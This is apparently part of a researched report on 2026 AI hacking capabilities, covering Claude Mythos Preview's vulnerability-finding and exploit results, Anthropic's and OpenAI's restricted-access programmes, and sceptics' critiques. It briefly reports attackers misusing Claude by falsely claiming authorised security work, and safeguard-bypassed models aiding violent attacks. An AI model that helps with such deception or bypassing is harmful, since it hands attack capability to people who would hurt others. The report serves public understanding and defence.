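The article's central idea was that a single AI agent could scan for vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them "faster and more persistently than hundreds of human hackers". CNN attributed this warning to "some experts", without naming them at that point, and gave no measurement. On 3 April the financial news site Benzinga dropped the "could" and "potentially", writing that agents "can" find and exploit flaws faster than human hackers, in *Anthropic, OpenAI's Next Models Could Be A 'Watershed' Event For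 Cybersecurity* (2026).

CNN's sentence contains three claims that researchers could test separately.

| Claim | What a test would compare | Closest evidence in early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds flaws faster | Confirmed new flaws that an agent and a team of experts find in the same code in the same time, with false alarms counted | Stamos said AI developers knew of thousands of flaws that they had not managed to check or repair |
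| An agent exploits flaws faster | Time from learning of a flaw to a working exploit against a normally defended system | Evan Peña of Armadin said AI made exploitation possible almost immediately after discovery; Stamos thought sophisticated exploits on demand were six months to a year away |
| An agent works without tiring and on many targets at once | Break-ins completed over days or weeks, at a stated cost, before defenders notice | One attacker, or a small group, used AI to get into more than 600 firewalls in under six weeks |

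The first claim depends on what "scan" means. Ordinary programs have long searched the internet for machines with a known flaw, faster than any number of people could, so an agent that did the same would be no great advance. Reading a program's code and finding a flaw nobody knew about is much harder, and doing it faster would produce the surge Kramer predicted.

Peña and Stamos may both have been right about exploitation, because some flaws are far harder to exploit than others. A fair test would therefore have to include flaws that are hard to exploit.

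Tireless work is the easiest of the three to believe, since software doesn't need to sleep. But an agent that loses track of what it has done gains little from running all night. Persistence also attracts attention, as it did for the spies who used Claude Code. Running many copies also costs money, and Anthropic's draft described Mythos as very expensive.

The word "hundreds" had the least evidence behind it. The closest published estimate was Jacob Klein's guess that AI had replaced a team of about ten in a campaign that people still directed. The comparison is also unclear without a stated skill level, because an agent might outwork hundreds of beginners without matching one expert.

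CNN quoted four experts by name: Kramer, Peña, Joe Lin of the cyber warfare company Twenty, and Eyal Sela of Gambit Security. All four worked for companies that sold security products or offensive tools, and CNN quoted no independent researcher who doubted the warning.

### What would be left for people

Peña was more cautious than Kramer about agents replacing operators because he doubted that models could tell what was worth stealing. His company had launched in March with $189.9 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*. A colleague was calling the product "the ultimate attacker". Peña's caution is more credible because it went against this advertising.

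It did not contradict all of it, however. In Help Net Security's *Armadin secures $189.9 million to counter AI-driven cyber threats*, Peña said that Armadin was putting decades of human experience in such tests into its models. That experience is more valuable if ordinary models lack it. Armadin also had a large partner by the end of April. Palo Alto Networks announced in *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* (2026) that it was offering customers an AI-driven attack on their own internet-facing systems.

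The spies and the extortionist of 2025 had already used Claude to help exploit what they stole, but a person set the goal each time. Peña may have meant the knowledge needed to choose a goal, such as which company holds a secret worth stealing. Those cases provide little evidence about whether a model could supply that knowledge.

Lin's official biography, USCC's *Joseph Lin Bio* (2026), describes his company, Twenty, as building "industrial-scale offensive cyber capabilities" for the United States and its allies. CNN introduced his view as a prediction that there would always be room for humans in an AI cyberattack, but he was describing what ought to happen when he said "we must ensure" that humans stay in control of decisions and outcomes. Criminals can ignore such a rule even if governments adopt it. Lin also assumed that "the machine handles the execution", which is close to what Kramer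 had said about operators.

Twenty sells automation but says its systems keep human judgment at the centre of key decisions, Virginia Business reported. In June it raised money at a valuation of $1 billion, and Lin said in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) that its purpose was to "industrialize cyber warfare". Kevin Mandia, Armadin's founder, thought defenders would have to give up more control than that, because nobody could keep a person involved in every defensive decision "and expect to win". The two positions are compatible, because a military attacker can often wait for someone to approve the next step, but a defender has to respond when the attack comes.

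Lin added that China and other adversaries might use leaks of American models to improve their own cyberweapons. The Mythos draft was of little use for this because it only described the model. The source code of Claude Code was probably more useful, but anyone who copied it would still need a capable model to use with it.

### The models behind Mythos

Kramer did not expect Anthropic to keep its lead. He told CNN that every developer's next model would pose a more severe threat than the last. The next models from OpenAI and Google would follow Mythos, he said, with open-source Chinese models "a few months behind them".

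The part about OpenAI was fairly likely to prove right. The Decoder had already reported that OpenAI had completed pretraining, the first main stage of training, on a model codenamed Spud. By 10 April, Fortune (2026) was writing that Spud could match Mythos in cybersecurity. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, also warned that new models could increase attacks within six months and would be available to anyone with a credit card and a computer. Benzinga repeated his warning on 3 April.

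Kramer's forecast about Chinese models was bolder and harder to judge. He expected them a few months after the OpenAI and Google models, but gave no dates for those. He also did not say whether a Chinese model had to equal Mythos or only be good enough to attack real companies. If the American models arrived in the spring or summer, the most natural reading is that he expected comparable Chinese ones before the end of 2026.

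Those models would be open-weight, so no developer could cut off criminals' access the way Anthropic had after the Mexican thefts. If Kramer was right, the head start for defenders described in Anthropic's draft would last only months, and many organisations were already taking weeks to repair flaws that attackers were exploiting.

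## Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest hacking models, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Selected organisations would use it to find and fix flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. A week later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work. Both companies wanted defenders to have the strongest models before attackers did, but they disagreed about how many defenders should get access and how to choose them.

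### Thousands of flaws, nearly all unpatched

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser in about a month of testing. The researchers gave the model a program on an isolated machine and asked it to find a vulnerability. It then read the code and tested possible flaws, in almost every case without further human help.

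The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. For 27 years, anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it. An attacker could have used this to take a company's network offline, though a crash alone would not have exposed its files. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it.

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, at well under $1,000 each before the cost of having people check them. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

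Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model's search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The discovery shows that the model could find flaws other tools had missed, but this one was not very dangerous, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.

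Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", but Carlini and colleagues wrote in the technical post that they could not be certain how severe the findings were. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. If its other ratings were as accurate, the model would have found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings for human review first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

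More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and Anthropic withheld their details. Anthropic had people check serious findings before reporting them, to avoid flooding software makers with bad reports. The checking took time, which was the bottleneck Stamos had described in March. The lack of patches therefore does not mean that software makers were ignoring the flaws.

The researchers acknowledged that the secrecy made their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published hashes (short digital fingerprints) of documents describing some of the undisclosed flaws and exploits. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches its hash and so existed in April. Until then, outsiders cannot judge a document's quality from its hash.

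### From flaws to working exploits

Anthropic's earlier models could already find serious flaws, but they rarely managed to exploit them. The researchers compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, on a set of vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

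Anthropic did not give the exact number of attempts for either model, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The 181 are successful attempts, many of which may have used the same flaw. The test was also easier than attacking a real browser because it left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had also helped them build complete attacks that broke out of a browser's sandbox, but the flaws were unpatched and they gave no details.

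In a broader test, the researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, across about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the model could cause from one to five, where five meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets, all of them fully patched. That is about one entry point in 700, but an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts may need only one success.

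Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a working exploit for it in several hours, with no help after the initial request. The flaw let an outsider take complete control of certain servers without a password. An independent research company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it.

The researchers also tested known flaws, which matter more to organisations that are slow to install patches. They gave Mythos Preview 100 flaws from 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. That pace came close to Stamos's "Patch Tuesday, exploit Wednesday". However, the patches were more than a year old, so the model could have learned about some of the flaws in training, and in a few cases it referred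 to published instructions. The two exploits that Anthropic described in detail also needed a permission that is switched off on most well-protected machines.

The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. Its only successful Linux exploits gave full control of a machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. The model also failed to exploit a serious flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate.

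Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. Professional testers estimated that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks, though nobody had timed them on the same task. Their estimate is still better evidence for CNN's claim about speed than anything CNN had cited.

These results mainly support the part of Kramer's argument about vulnerability researchers. Carlini and colleagues tested software on their own machines, with no defenders watching for an intruder, so the results provide much less evidence about whether the model could replace the operators who find their way through an unfamiliar network without getting caught.

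### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held the model back because it expected other developers to have similar ones soon. It thought AI would help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since software makers could find flaws before shipping their code, but that attackers might gain more in the meantime. Giving the model first to the makers of widely used software would let them repair some flaws before attackers could gain that advantage.

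Anthropic's 11 founding partners were three companies with large cloud businesses (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three that design chips or devices (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Apple), three that sell security products (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. News reports often gave the total as about 40, which seems to leave out the founding partners.

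Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, enough for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Volunteers who maintained open-source software could apply for access. The company said that within 90 days it would report publicly on what it had learned.

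Axios reported in *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) that most companies with access to Mythos Preview or OpenAI's model were looking for flaws in their own internal systems.

Security vendors among the partners were impressed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike called the model's abilities a "wake-up call" for the whole industry, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a blog post quoted by Cyber Daily, an Australian trade publication, Palo Alto Networks' product and technology chief, Lee Klarich, wrote that such abilities "will not stay contained". Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so they knew more about it than most commentators. But they also had reasons to praise it, because Anthropic had given them early access and credits, and a frightening model helps companies like CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell protection.

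Klarich's remark was awkward for Anthropic, however, because it implied that the head start would be short. Klarich expected similar advances from other big developers, Chinese models and open-source ones. On the day of the announcement, Wendi Whitmore, a colleague at Palo Alto Networks, told a conference audience that a model with similar abilities would be in the wild within weeks or months.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

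OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and promised participants $10 million in credits. On 14 April it announced a much larger version. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set a target of thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software.

Through the programme, OpenAI wanted its models to refuse less often when it knew who was asking. A request to find a flaw and show that it is exploitable may come from a software maker or a thief, and a cautious model will refuse both. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier GPT models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

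The software developer Simon Willison explained on his blog that individuals could prove their identity with a photograph of a government document, which an outside company, Persona, checked. He found OpenAI's announcement "difficult to follow" (Willison, 2026). Companies applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). People who passed the basic check got existing models that were less likely to refuse security work.

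Only customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malicious software. At first OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit use of the model where it could not see what customers were doing, such as through another company's platform.

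OpenAI was therefore not going to give its most permissive model to all of the "thousands" of defenders, so comparing them with Glasswing's fifty or so organisations exaggerates the difference between the programmes. OpenAI's announcement also included no figures for how well GPT-5.4-Cyber could find or exploit flaws, so readers could not tell from it whether the two companies were restricting equally dangerous models.

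| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
| How defenders got in | Anthropic chose most of them; open-source maintainers could apply | They applied and OpenAI checked their identity, with stricter checks for higher tiers |
| Size in April 2026 | 11 founding partners and more than 40 other organisations | Planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with fewer getting GPT-5.4-Cyber |
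| Credits for users | Up to $100 million | $10 million, promised in February |
| What everyone else could use | Earlier Claude models | Ordinary GPT-5.4, with safeguards |

OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to government agencies on 14 April, but a week later it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 people who defend federal systems. Axios reported that agencies would go through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also talking to US state governments and had begun briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

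Anthropic included at least two federal bodies in its programme from early on. The National Security Agency was testing Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### What the companies told Congress

On 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported the briefings five days later. A committee aide told Axios that the companies had discussed their new models, what these meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic described its briefing as part of its regular contact with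 Congress.

Because the briefings were classified, OpenAI's exact words are not public. The aide's account does not mention biological weapons, which OpenAI had warned about publicly ten months earlier, in June 2025. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected coming models to reach a high level of risk, particularly because they could help people with little expertise. Sam Altman later warned about both biological weapons and cyberattacks in an interview with Axios, and said a catastrophic cyberattack within a year was "totally possible".

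Members of the committee seemed more shaken by another briefing that week, which showed how AI models with bypassed safeguards could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles was struck by how much of the technology was "readily off the shelf". Neither Project Glasswing nor the vetting for GPT-5.4-Cyber would affect models that people could already get.

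### Who should get the models

OpenAI presented its programme as fairer than Anthropic's. It did not think any company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and Fouad Matin, one of its security researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that wider access would help organisations such as local water utilities. Axios described companies and agencies outside the programmes as "clamoring" for the tools.

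Matin and Lehane had a commercial interest in this argument, since every organisation that Anthropic left out was a possible customer for OpenAI, but the argument is reasonable. Anthropic's founding partners included some of the world's richest companies, which already employed large security teams. A water utility has fewer people to search for flaws and might gain more from a capable model. But it would also need staff to run the model and fix the flaws it found. Much of its software would come from suppliers, and giving them the model could protect thousands of utilities at once from flaws in that software.

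Wider access also gives attackers more chances to use the models. The spies and the extortionist who misused Claude in 2025 both claimed to be doing authorised security work. An identity check makes that lie riskier, but it cannot establish what someone intends to do. OpenAI therefore also relied on monitoring, so it was wary of customers whose activity it could not see.

Stanislav Fort, who runs the security company AISLE, thought Anthropic's caution made more sense for exploits than for finding flaws. AISLE had just reported that widely available models could find some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Firefox tests support the distinction, because they showed a far larger jump in exploitation than anyone had shown in discovery. Anthropic also advised defenders without Mythos Preview to start searching with Opus 4.6, which it said could find many hundreds of flaws.

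Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute compared the staged releases to the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. "It's the same debate we've had for decades", Lee told Axios. The comparison is useful, but a model can keep finding new flaws, so a developer holding one back has no release point as obvious as the patch a researcher waits for after reporting a single flaw. Lee also thought the industry could not go back, because existing models could already find flaws in old code.

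Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions that some observers suspected Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview widely. The leaked draft had said the model was very expensive to run, so cost may have made the decision to restrict it easier even if safety was the main reason. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that Anthropic had called the model "literally too powerful to release". Anthropic's stated position was less absolute. It hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

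The restriction could give defenders more time to prepare only if it kept others from using Mythos Preview. According to press reports, people without permission gained access anyway, so defenders could not assume that they alone had the model while Anthropic kept it off the market. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing a copy of it, because the developer can still cut off the intruders. But even temporary access could be enough to find a flaw and write an exploit, and both would remain useful after the account was closed.

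In April, Constellation Research acknowledged in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) that OpenAI's move might look like "Anthropic envy", but it thought both companies were settling into a safer way of releasing models that could do harm. By 7 May OpenAI was offering the newer GPT-5.5 through Trusted Access and beginning a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

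Over the following months Anthropic's system came to resemble OpenAI's. In April Anthropic had promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work its new safeguards blocked. On 6 October it expanded the programme to three tiers, and security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. All three included Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model in the Mythos line. Members of Project Glasswing moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

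## The sceptics' case, April to June 2026

Critics began to question Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement on 7 April. Some accused Anthropic of chasing publicity. Others said that cheaper models could do the same work, that the company had left out the figures needed to judge its claims, or that most organisations had more basic problems to fix. These objections did not depend on each other, so a critic could accuse Anthropic of seeking publicity and still accept that the model was a real advance.

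### Schneier on publicity and who gains

On 13 April, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic", and a successful one, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* on his blog, Schneier on Security. He complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims without examining them. He thought OpenAI was trying to get some of the attention when it described its own model as equally frightening.

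In the same post Schneier accepted much of what Anthropic had claimed. He wrote that the new models could turn flaws into effective exploits without human help, combine several flaws into one attack, and do more in response to a single request. He thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem, but that nobody could date the big change, which might have come six months earlier or might still be six months away.

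By May Schneier was harsher about Anthropic's motives. He wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company did not seem to have the resources to offer such an expensive model to everyone, and that hinting at abilities without proving them was a good way to raise its valuation. Yet in April he and David Lie had called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Both judgements could be right. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but they don't show whether the model works.

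Schneier also changed his mind about whether attackers or defenders would gain first. On 13 April he thought defenders had a temporary advantage, because an AI could find a flaw for someone to fix more easily than it could find and exploit one. On 14 May he wrote that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing". He did not explain the change, but by May he may have been counting a flaw as fixed only once the update was installed. The April post compared tasks for an AI, while the May essay also discussed systems that nobody can patch and others that nobody bothers to patch.

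Schneier's view of the long run was steadier. On 28 April he and Barath Raghavan wrote on Schneier on Security that defenders would benefit "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. They expected phones, browsers and major internet services to do well, because their makers can test and deliver repairs quickly. Fridges, cars and electrical transformers would do worse, because their owners rarely update them. In large cloud systems, thousands of services interact, so even a defender with a good model may struggle to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. By May he was also counting on AI to write safer software in the first place.

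In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin similarly forecast a difficult 2026 and 2027 before defenders benefit. In this account, an attacker's useful stock is the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. Their finds will rarely overlap, so the attacker keeps about 10. If better models let each side find 500, the defender will also have found about half of the attacker's flaws, leaving about 250. The attacker's stock falls back to about 10 only when each side finds 990.

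With these invented numbers, better tools make things worse for a long time before making them better. The calculation assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, which overstates their speed. It also assumes that the two sides search independently, which may understate how often defenders find the same flaws as attackers, because people using similar models will tend to find the same ones.

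### AISLE's experiment with small models

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE published the test that sceptics cited most. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" as Mythos Preview on flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

AISLE gave the models the vulnerable code instead of having them search for it. For the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, it isolated the one vulnerable function and gave it to eight models, with an explanation of what the function did and which data came from outside. Each model assessed the code once, without tools. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of Mythos Preview's price.

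The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and AISLE again gave the models the relevant code. One small model worked out the whole problem and proposed roughly the right fix, and another solved most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, wrongly described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios". Fort concluded that ability in security work was "jagged", meaning that a model could be excellent at one task and hopeless at the next, whatever its size or price.

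Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a whole program to search, while AISLE showed the models it tested the relevant code and asked whether it contained a flaw. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Mythos Preview's task to looking for a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to looking for one beside two pieces of straw.

AISLE had also tested only flawed code at first. Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three models were wrong about the repaired code every time, and only one was right every time. Fort added the results to his post and acknowledged that a model that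 made such errors would "drown maintainers in noise" without a system around it to catch them.

False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole program. If a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones will produce about 100 false alarms for one real flaw. AISLE's false-alarm rate was far higher than 1%. However, the repaired function was probably harder to judge than most, because it closely resembled the flawed one.

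Fort replied that nobody would use a small model alone. Good scaffolding picks out suspicious code, passes it to the model and checks the answers, and Anthropic's scaffolding did much the same. He argued that cheap models could then search everything, like "a thousand adequate detectives" in place of one brilliant one. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Fort described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and said he was not claiming that Mythos Preview lacked ability.

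AISLE's own record was better evidence. Since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects, including all 12 repaired in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI was therefore finding serious flaws in well-tested code before Mythos Preview. The record does not show that small models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and Fort did not say which model had found which flaws. He later complained in the comments on an essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, that critics were confusing this record with AISLE's "toy experiments". The essay's author replied that the original post had relied on those experiments for its claim.

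Another company, Vidoc, got mixed results from larger models already on sale. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

AISLE's evidence was weakest on exploits. When Fort asked the small models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they gave sensible outlines, but none found the crucial step in Mythos Preview's exploit, and AISLE did not test any of their plans. Fort conceded that the new model was distinctive in this respect. He argued that defenders seldom need a complete exploit and more often need reliable ways to find, check and fix flaws.

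Fort's conclusion suited his company, AISLE, which builds a system for finding and repairing flaws. In his post, he argued that a lasting commercial advantage would come from the system, not the model. Customers who thought only Mythos Preview could do the job would have less reason to hire AISLE. The company later used the same experiment to promote specialist products in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. To his credit, Fort published the transcripts and the embarrassing results on repaired code.

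Other people often cited Fort's work without his caveats. Schneier wrote on 13 April that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's finds, without mentioning that the models had been shown where to look, and the first reader to comment corrected him. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport listed Fort's experiment alongside a seemingly separate finding from the head of the AI company Hugging Face. The words he quoted for the second finding match AISLE's summary almost exactly, so he probably counted one experiment twice.

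### Missing error rates and comparisons

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, called the announcement "a marketing post". Her main objection, made in The Observer on 12 April, was that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (how often the model reported flaws that did not exist) and no comparison with existing tools.

Both omissions make a claim of "thousands" of flaws hard to interpret. If 900 of a model's 1,000 reports are real, it has saved its users a lot of work, but if only 50 are real, somebody has to read 20 reports to find each useful one. If an older tool with the same budget would have found 800 of the 900, the new model is only a modest improvement.

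Schneier and Lie made the same complaint about the contractors' review of 198 reports. They called the result "impressive, but incomplete", because it did not show how many false alarms the model had produced before anyone filtered its output. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, went through the 244-page system card, in which Anthropic described the model's tests and risks. He reported in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, that the card's cybersecurity chapter contained no count of zero-days, no list of flaws and no false-positive rate.

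Anthropic could fairly answer that it had published its counts elsewhere and could not describe flaws that still had no patch. But an overall error rate would not have helped attackers, so the need for secrecy does not excuse leaving it out. The complaint about comparisons is less fair, because Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview against its earlier models. It compared them on the Firefox flaws and on about a thousand open-source projects where the models had to find their own ways to crash the software, and the new model did far better each time. But these were all Anthropic's own models, and Khlaaf had asked about existing tools.

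Anthropic later released figures that partly met Khlaaf's objection. Of 23,019 findings, people had checked 1,752 and judged 90.6% of those to be real. Ottenheimer objected that this rate described only the checked findings, which were less than 8% of the total. Anthropic had said in April that it sent the most severe findings for checking first. If it was still doing so, the error rate among the unchecked findings might be higher or lower.

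By then Anthropic had disclosed 530 flaws and software makers had patched 75. Ottenheimer asked why Anthropic did not send a finished patch with every report, since a model that can recognise a flaw should have a good idea of how to fix it. A maintainer would still have to check that the patch worked and broke nothing else, but starting from a draft could save volunteers some time.

Schneier and Lie also called for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers. They worried most about specialised software, such as the programs inside medical devices and factory controls. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, so Mythos Preview might do badly on such software by itself. But an attacker who knew a system well could supply the missing knowledge, and Schneier and Lie doubted that the fifty or so organisations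 with access had enough experts in these fields to find the flaws first. They had no test results to support this reasoning, and outside testers, including a British government institute, were only beginning to publish theirs.

### Basic defences

A reader of Schneier and Lie's essay wondered whether anyone needed Mythos Preview to break into medical devices or regional banks, given how insecure their software usually was. In *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, Reed Albergotti (2026) made this argument about computer systems in general, comparing them to bicycles in a public rack, some with strong locks, some with flimsy ones and many with none. AI gives thieves better lock cutters, but they already have an endless supply of unlocked bikes. "More bikes will be stolen, but only marginally so", he wrote.

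Mohammad Ahmad, a cybersecurity researcher at West Virginia University, was impressed by the model but thought it mostly reflected how people behave and how fragile their systems already were. The trade publication Computer Weekly put the question to its panel of security practitioners and published one reply as *The truth about Claude Mythos is less dramatic than it seems*.

In Verizon's study, exploited flaws were the first step in a breach more than twice as often as stolen or misused credentials. The simplest form of the sceptics' argument, that most breaches start with a weak password, does not fit that finding. A broader version fits the data much better, because passwords mattered more at later stages and organisations were slow to repair flaws that criminals were already using. The winter's firewall break-ins had not required a software flaw.

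The firewall break-ins also show what is wrong with the bicycle comparison. Albergotti assumed that AI would help thieves only with the locked bikes, but here it helped a person of modest skill break into far more poorly secured systems, the equivalent of unlocked bikes, than one person could normally manage. Old flaws also become more dangerous if a model can write an exploit for one in less than a day, as Mythos Preview did. An organisation that installs every patch promptly is still exposed to zero-days.

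Basic defences can limit the damage even when an attacker uses a zero-day. Schneier and Raghavan advised putting devices that are hard to patch behind strict, constantly updated firewalls, and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. If the hospital had done this, a thief who broke into the file-transfer server might get no further. The practitioners therefore had a strong case about what organisations should do first, but a much weaker one for thinking that AI had changed little.

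On 20 May, a month after the release, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears were looking exaggerated. But a month was a short trial, and most attackers could not use the model. Anthropic had hoped for a quiet spring, so a quiet spring could not show that the model would have been harmless in general use.

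### Disputing the size of the change, or denying it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the most thorough independent answer to the sceptics on 11 June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them measuring how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

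Epoch AI was much less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI thought the model's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

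Most of the sceptics disputed the size of the change. Schneier and Raghavan called Mythos Preview "a real but incremental step", but warned that people overlook how far such steps add up, since no model from five years earlier could have found these flaws. Ahmad and Albergotti also accepted that it was an advance. Fort disputed the idea that only Anthropic had such abilities. Khlaaf objected that without error rates and comparisons with existing tools, nobody outside the company could tell whether the change was large or small.

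Newport came closest to denying that there had been a significant change, saying he saw no evidence of one. Besides AISLE's experiment, he cited a complaint that Anthropic had switched off some of Firefox's protections for its test. This makes the result less alarming for people who use the real browser. But Opus 4.6 was tested on the same weakened Firefox and did far worse, so the missing protections cannot explain the difference between the models. Newport's case in June would have been stronger if he had limited his doubt to finding flaws.

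## Outside tests of what the models can do, April to July 2026

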